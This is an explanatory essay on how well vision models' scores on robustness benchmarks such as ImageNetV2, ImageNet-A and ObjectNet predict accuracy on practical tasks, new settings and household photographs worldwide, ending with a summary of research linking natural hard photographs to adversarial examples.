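Three families of large vision models appeared in 2025. Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder learned from billions of images with text, much like CLIP. Meta's DINOv3 learned from about 1.7 billion images without any text. Its developers then trained only a final layer on ImageNet's labels. The table gives the developers' own scores for their largest models, rounded to the nearest per cent, and CLIP's for comparison. The last column is the drop from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 in percentage points.

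| Model | Date | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | Drop on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | January 2021 | 76 | 70 | 77 | 72 | 6 |
| SigLIP 2 | February 2025 | 85 | 80 | not reported | 88 | 5 |
| Perception Encoder | April 2025 | 85 | 80 | 93 | 88 | 5 |
| DINOv3 | August 2025 | 88 | 81 | 87 | 79 | 7 |

Perception Encoder scores higher on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but those test sets have fewer classes. ImageNet-A has 200 and the usual ObjectNet test has 113, compared with ImageNet's 1,000, and they leave out many of the fine distinctions that make ImageNet difficult, such as those between dog breeds. The higher scores therefore don't show that unusual photographs are easier for the model. A fair comparison would use its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes, which is higher than its accuracy on all 1,000. ImageNetV2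 has the same classes as ImageNet, so that comparison does not have this problem.

The drop on ImageNetV2 has hardly changed since 2021. The linear fit from Recht and colleagues predicts that a model with 85% on ImageNet will score about 74% on ImageNetV2, so SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder have an effective robustness of about 6 points, the same as CLIP. Their gains over CLIP on ImageNetV2 are therefore about what their gains on ImageNet predict. Google's CoCa, also trained on images and text, had already reached about 81% on ImageNetV2 in 2022.

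DINOv3 supports Fang and colleagues' conclusion that text is not essential, because it was trained only on images and still scored 87% on ImageNet-A and 79% on ObjectNet. It scored lower on ObjectNet than the two models trained with text, although it is more accurate on ImageNet. This may be because its last layer was trained on ImageNet's photographs, which would fit the loss of robustness in fine-tuned CLIP models. The three models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

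Developers of multimodal chat models, which give written answers to questions about pictures, seldom report scores on these test sets. Such scores would also be hard to compare with those of image classifiers, because they depend on whether the tester supplies the list of 1,000 classes and how strictly the tester marks the answers. For example, a chat model may answer "dog" for a photograph labelled "Norwich terrier".

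The best models have little room left to improve on ImageNet-A. Perception Encoder's 93% is above the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for people, and Guo's volunteer thought about 10% of the labels were wrong among the images they could decide on. Models could gain a few more points by reproducing the labelling mistakes or by having seen the photographs before. ObjectNet has a little more room, since people scored around 95% in a small trial by Barbu and colleagues, about 7 points above the best models in the table.

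The highest achievable score is harder to estimate for ImageNetV2. ReImageNet's corrections imply that about 11% of the labels in the original validation set are wrong, so a classifier that always named the right object would score about 89% on that set, barely more than DINOv3. A model can exceed that figure by learning the labellers' habits. Faulty labels and slightly harder photographs in ImageNetV2 could account for some of the remaining drop of 5 to 7 points, but the developers' single-label scores are not enough to tell how much.

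## Do these drops predict failures outside benchmarks?

Results on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet cannot show how often a classifier will be wrong on a practical task, such as counting animals in camera-trap pictures or screening eye photographs for disease, though each benchmark supports a narrower conclusion. Researchers have also tested classifiers directly on practical tasks, and their results agree only partly with the benchmarks.

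### What each kind of test set can establish

ImageNetV2 shows the effect of a small, unintended change in how a test set is made. Recht and colleagues copied ImageNet's procedure closely, and scores still fell by almost 12 points. Someone who gathers photographs with less care should expect a model's score to move by several points, but cannot know in advance whether it will rise or fall. Networks scored about two points higher on TopImages, another test set drawn from the same pool of new photographs, than on the original test set. Subtracting 12 points from a model's ImageNet accuracy therefore does not predict its accuracy on someone's own photographs.

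ImageNet-A demonstrates that certain failures exist and that separately trained networks share them. This matters to anyone who runs a second classifier as a check on the first, because the second may make the same mistakes. But ImageNet-A does not show how often such photographs turn up. If a share *h* of a user's photographs is as hard as those in ImageNet-A, then

overall accuracy = (1 − *h*) × accuracy on the other photographs + *h* × accuracy on the hard ones

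A network with 2% accuracy on hard photographs and 98% on the rest is right 97% of the time if 1% of the photographs are hard, but 87% of the time if 11% are. The user has to find the share of hard photographs from their own data.

A program randomly assigned the room, viewpoint and rotation for ObjectNet's photos, so the dataset can isolate how each one affects accuracy. A shopkeeper who mounts a camera on the ceiling can learn from it that an unusual viewpoint will probably lower accuracy. With reliable accuracies for each viewpoint, the shopkeeper could weight them by how often each viewpoint occurs in the shop. The result would still be an accuracy on movable household objects that people photographed at home with their phones.

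The direct way to estimate a classifier's error rate is to label a random sample of the pictures it will be used on. If it classifies 85% of 400 such pictures correctly, the margin of error is about 3.6 percentage points either way. The estimate holds only for the place and period the sample came from.

### Practical tasks with their own training data

Users usually adapt a network to their task before using it. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested whether networks with higher ImageNet accuracy are better starting points. They chose six datasets that experts had collected for a particular purpose rather than gathered from the web. They then fine-tuned 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 56.5% to 83.4%, on each dataset, searching for the best training settings each time.

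For each task, they fitted a line relating the score to ImageNet accuracy, using the networks above 70% on ImageNet and a scale from 0 to 100 for every score. The slope is the number of points gained on the task for each point gained on ImageNet.

| Task | Classes | Training images | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap pictures | 15 | 14,071 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | 5 | 2,930 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
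| Proteins in microscope images | 28 | 22,582 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Melanoma in skin photographs | 2 | 46,372 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 5 | 17,118 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Land use in satellite images | 10 | 21,600 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Classifiers that scored ten points higher on ImageNet tended to score about 11 points higher on ImageNetV2, but only about one point higher on the camera-trap pictures and almost no higher on four of the other tasks.

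A flat line can mean that a task is nearly solved, as with the satellite images, on which every network above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5%. The networks still had room to improve on the eye photographs, which come from a Kaggle competition scored by agreement with clinicians. Perfect agreement scores 1, and the winning entry reached 0.936. When Fang and colleagues added training photographs, used larger images and altered them more strongly, their ResNet-50 rose by at least 0.03 to 0.896. ResNet-152, which is more accurate on ImageNet, reached 0.890 with the same changes.

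An earlier study by Kornblith and colleagues found that better ImageNet networks did consistently better on 12 other datasets, all collected from the web, often through searches on Flickr or Google. Fang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 part of that study with their own methods and also found a strong correlation, so their methods do not explain the difference between the two studies. The number of classes does not explain it either, since CIFAR-10 has only ten. Fang and colleagues conjectured that a large enough model trained on enough web pictures will do well on almost any test set from the web, but is not guaranteed to do well on microscope slides.

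The evidence against a relation is weaker than the six flat lines suggest. With 19 networks or fewer, a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and none of the six does. The data are therefore consistent with either no relation or a modest one. On the melanoma photographs, the networks' ranking matched their ImageNet ranking more closely when the researchers measured plain accuracy instead of the competition's own measure. A large CLIP model also beat all 19 networks on four of the six tasks. The study gives good reason not to choose between modern networks by a few points of ImageNet accuracy, but it does not show that newer networks are useless for practical work.

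Some networks did seem to suit practical tasks in general. For every task except the satellite images, a network's average score on the other practical datasets helped to predict its score, even after accounting for its ImageNet accuracy.

These results are compatible with the close relation between accuracy on ImageNet and on ImageNetV2, because tests such as ImageNetV2 apply a finished classifier to new photographs of the same classes, while every network here was first trained on the task's own pictures. The camera-trap test used only locations where the networks had training pictures, so it does not show how accurate they would be with a camera at a new location.

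### New hospitals, cameras and years

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets to test such changes, with advice from specialists in each field. Six contain images, and the others contain molecules, online comments, product reviews and program code. In most of them, a network trains on data from some settings, such as three hospitals or 200 cameras, and the test data come from others. These are the results for five of the image tasks:

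| Task | What changes | Familiar setting | New setting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue samples | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| Land use in satellite images, worst region | Years | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| Animal species | Camera | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Finding heads of wheat | Country | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| Genetic treatment of cells | Laboratory batch | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |

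The scores are percentage accuracies, except those for animal species. The animal species scores average a measure of precision and recall over all species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

A lower score in a new setting may only mean that its pictures are harder, a problem that also affected ImageNetV2. Wheat grows more densely in some countries, for example, and crowded heads are harder to tell apart. The cleanest check is to keep the test pictures fixed and change the training data, which Koh and colleagues did for the wheat, satellite and cell images. The "familiar" score for these comes from a network that had also trained on some data from the new settings. It scored 10 to 16 points higher on the new settings than a network trained without that data, so the pictures there were not simply too hard.

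The tumour result lacks this control because the two scores come from different hospitals' samples. It also varied widely across several training runs of the same network, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points in accuracy at the new hospital.

Sometimes a gap between groups isn't caused by unfamiliar data. Koh and colleagues also used police records from New York to train a simple model to predict whether a stopped pedestrian was carrying a weapon. The model was much less precise for Black pedestrians than for white ones. Training it only on stops of Black pedestrians did not help. Its precision was 13.1%, compared with 13.5% when it was trained on everyone. The researchers suspected that the records for some groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

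WILDS leaves out this dataset and others in which a change of setting caused little or no loss, because a large drop was one of the conditions for inclusion. It selects datasets for difficulty, much as ImageNet-A selects photographs. The gaps in the table therefore show that large losses occur in realistic applications, but not how common they are.

Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods that use information about where each example came from. CORAL trains a network to compute similar features in every setting, IRM trains it to use features that support the same decision rule everywhere, and Group DRO gives the most weight to the setting with the highest error. At the new hospital their accuracies were 59.5%, 64.2% and 68.4%, all below the 70.3% of ordinary training. With new cameras, CORAL gained less than two points over ordinary training and the others lost at least seven.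 On one dataset of online comments, ordinary training averaged 92.2% over all comments but only 56.0% on the worst-served group, which Group DRO raised to 70.0%.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, a classifier's accuracy in the familiar setting predicted its accuracy in the new one well for satellite images but hardly at all for tumour samples. A user cannot tell which case a new application resembles without labelling some of the new data.

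Changes can also compound. In the satellite images, accuracy differed between regions of the world only when the test images also came from later years than the training images, so a check for regional differences before deployment would have found none.

### Household photographs from around the world

Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, studied regional differences in classifier accuracy on ordinary photographs. They used two collections of household objects, which the households photographed and labelled. DollarStreet has about 38,000 pictures from 54 countries, and GeoDE has about 61,000 from six regions.

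One study matched the objects in DollarStreet to ImageNet's classes and tested 98 models, from early networks to large CLIP models. Each ten-point increase in ImageNet accuracy came with an increase of 11.8 points on ImageNetV2 and 14.6 on ObjectNet, but only 5.3 on DollarStreet. Models that did better on ImageNet still tended to do better on DollarStreet, and a straight-line fit to ImageNet accuracy accounted for 93% of the variation in DollarStreet accuracy between models. A user could therefore rank models by ImageNet accuracy but would overestimate the gain from choosing a better one.

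Accuracy rose by 33.5 points on GeoDE between the weakest and strongest models, compared with 37.7 on ImageNetV2 and 18.9 on DollarStreet. Richards and colleagues describe the lag as consistent across GeoDE and DollarStreet, but by this measure GeoDE is closer to ImageNetV2 than to DollarStreet.

Average accuracy also doesn't show how errors differ by region. Models did best on pictures from Europe and worst on pictures from Africa. On DollarStreet, this gap averaged 14.5 points for ResNets and was 17.0 points for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE, the gaps were 5.0 and 6.5 points. Among all 98 models, the DollarStreet gap was more than three times as large for the strongest model as for the weakest.

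The tripling of the gap sounds worse than it is. Since ResNets and the best CLIP model differ by only 2.5 points, most of the growth must come from models weaker than the ResNets, and a model that recognises very little cannot have a large gap. For instance, a model with 15% accuracy in Europe and 7.5% in Africa has the same gap on the probit scale as one with 50% and 34.5%, but about half the gap in points. The evidence is stronger that the gap did not shrink as models improved. The gap in points, rather than on the probit scale, is also what matters to a household whose pictures the software misreads.

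Five training methods that had improved scores on other tests hardly changed the gap for a ResNet-50. Four of them narrowed it on either DollarStreet or GeoDE and widened it on the other. The fifth, AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each training picture, narrowed it by one point on DollarStreet and two on GeoDE.

Retraining on more varied pictures helped much more. Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet-trained vision transformer on part of DollarStreet. Its accuracy on the rest of DollarStreet rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the gap between regions fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points. Some of this improvement may come from learning what DollarStreet's makers meant by each class name. The result on GeoDE is better evidence because the network had not trained on any of its pictures. Accuracy there rose from 65.4% to 77.0%, and the gap fell from 4.9 to 1.6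 points. The original network evidently already computed much of the useful information, but its last layer had not learned to use it.

### Hard photographs in AI safety research

AI safety researchers were interested in unfamiliar inputs before any of these test sets existed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) used an imagined household cleaning robot to illustrate how AI systems could cause accidents. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), one of the problems it raised was how to keep a system reliable in circumstances that differ from its training. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2021) put robustness first among four research problems, with an emphasis on long-term risks and rare events. Its robustness agenda covers both unusual situations and inputs from people who want the system to fail.

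Much of the earlier research on robustness studied tiny changes to pixels. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked which real threats these changes represent, and found that few real attackers must start from a given picture and keep the change invisible. For example, someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to get it past software that recognises the broadcast, but can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with obvious changes as long as they can follow the fight.

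Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by which pictures they may submit. Some must preserve the content of a given picture. Others may submit any picture that contains a certain thing, or any that would not arouse suspicion, and some may submit anything at all. Gilmer and colleagues defined an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. The photographs in ImageNet-A don't fit that definition, because the people who took them were not trying to fool anyone. But an attacker who is free to choose the picture could copy the method behind ImageNet-A by collecting photographs and submitting one that a similar classifier gets wrong.

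Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found a connection between deliberate perturbations and ordinary mistakes. They considered a picture to which someone adds random noise of strength *σ* in every pixel value. If a classifier with a flat boundary between classes gets a share *μ* of the noisy copies wrong, the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error is

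distance = −*σ* × Φ⁻¹(*μ*)

where Φ⁻¹ is the conversion to the probit scale. With *σ* = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical noisy copy lies 0.1 × √3072 = 5.54 away from the original. The nearest error is thus more than 20 times closer than the random changes that cause an error only once in a hundred tries.

The formula assumes a flat boundary, which neural networks do not have. Still, when Ford and colleagues searched for the nearest errors of several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most were at about the predicted distance. Adversarial examples close to a picture are therefore unsurprising, given how often the network fails on noisy copies of it. The formula also implies that such examples are hard to remove, because doubling the distance from 0.23 to 0.46 would require the error rate under the same noise to fall from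 1% to less than two in a million.

They recommended that anyone who proposes a defence against tiny perturbations also test it on randomly corrupted images, such as those in ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with added noise, blur and similar damage. This can expose defences that only make the nearest error harder for an attacker's program to find. But the connection they established is with random noise, and it doesn't extend to new photographs. Adversarially trained networks lost about as much accuracy on ImageNetV2 as other networks with the same ImageNet accuracy.

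### Reliability and security as separate problems

Even if all of this is true, average reliability and defence against an attacker are arguably different problems. A classifier that is right 99% of the time may satisfy someone sorting holiday photographs, but an attacker needs only one error. If the errors are independent, an attacker who can try 500 photographs has a better than 99% chance of finding one.

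Gilmer and colleagues also pointed out that it matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker has to settle on a method before seeing the classifier, the defender can train on examples of the fixed kind of input that method produces. Defending is much harder if the attacker can study the finished classifier and respond. A published test set is like an attacker who moves first and then stops. By 2025 the best models had nearly mastered ImageNet-A, but an attacker would have moved on to photographs that the newer models get wrong, as Taesiri and colleagues did for ImageNet-Hard. A high score on ImageNet-A is therefore good evidence that a model copes with difficult photographs of that kind, but very weak evidence that it would withstand an attack.

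Basart, one of the researchers behind ImageNet-A, defined robustness broadly as a system continuing to function under changing conditions. This covers both distribution shift and adversarial examples, but he argued that researchers make better progress when they keep the two separate. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to May 2025, makes a similar division. It treats accuracy under distribution shift as part of reliability, covers security in its own chapter under responsibility, and leaves deliberate misuse to other work.

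The division is not complete, because Yang and colleagues list adversarial training as a way to handle distribution shift, even though it slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A.
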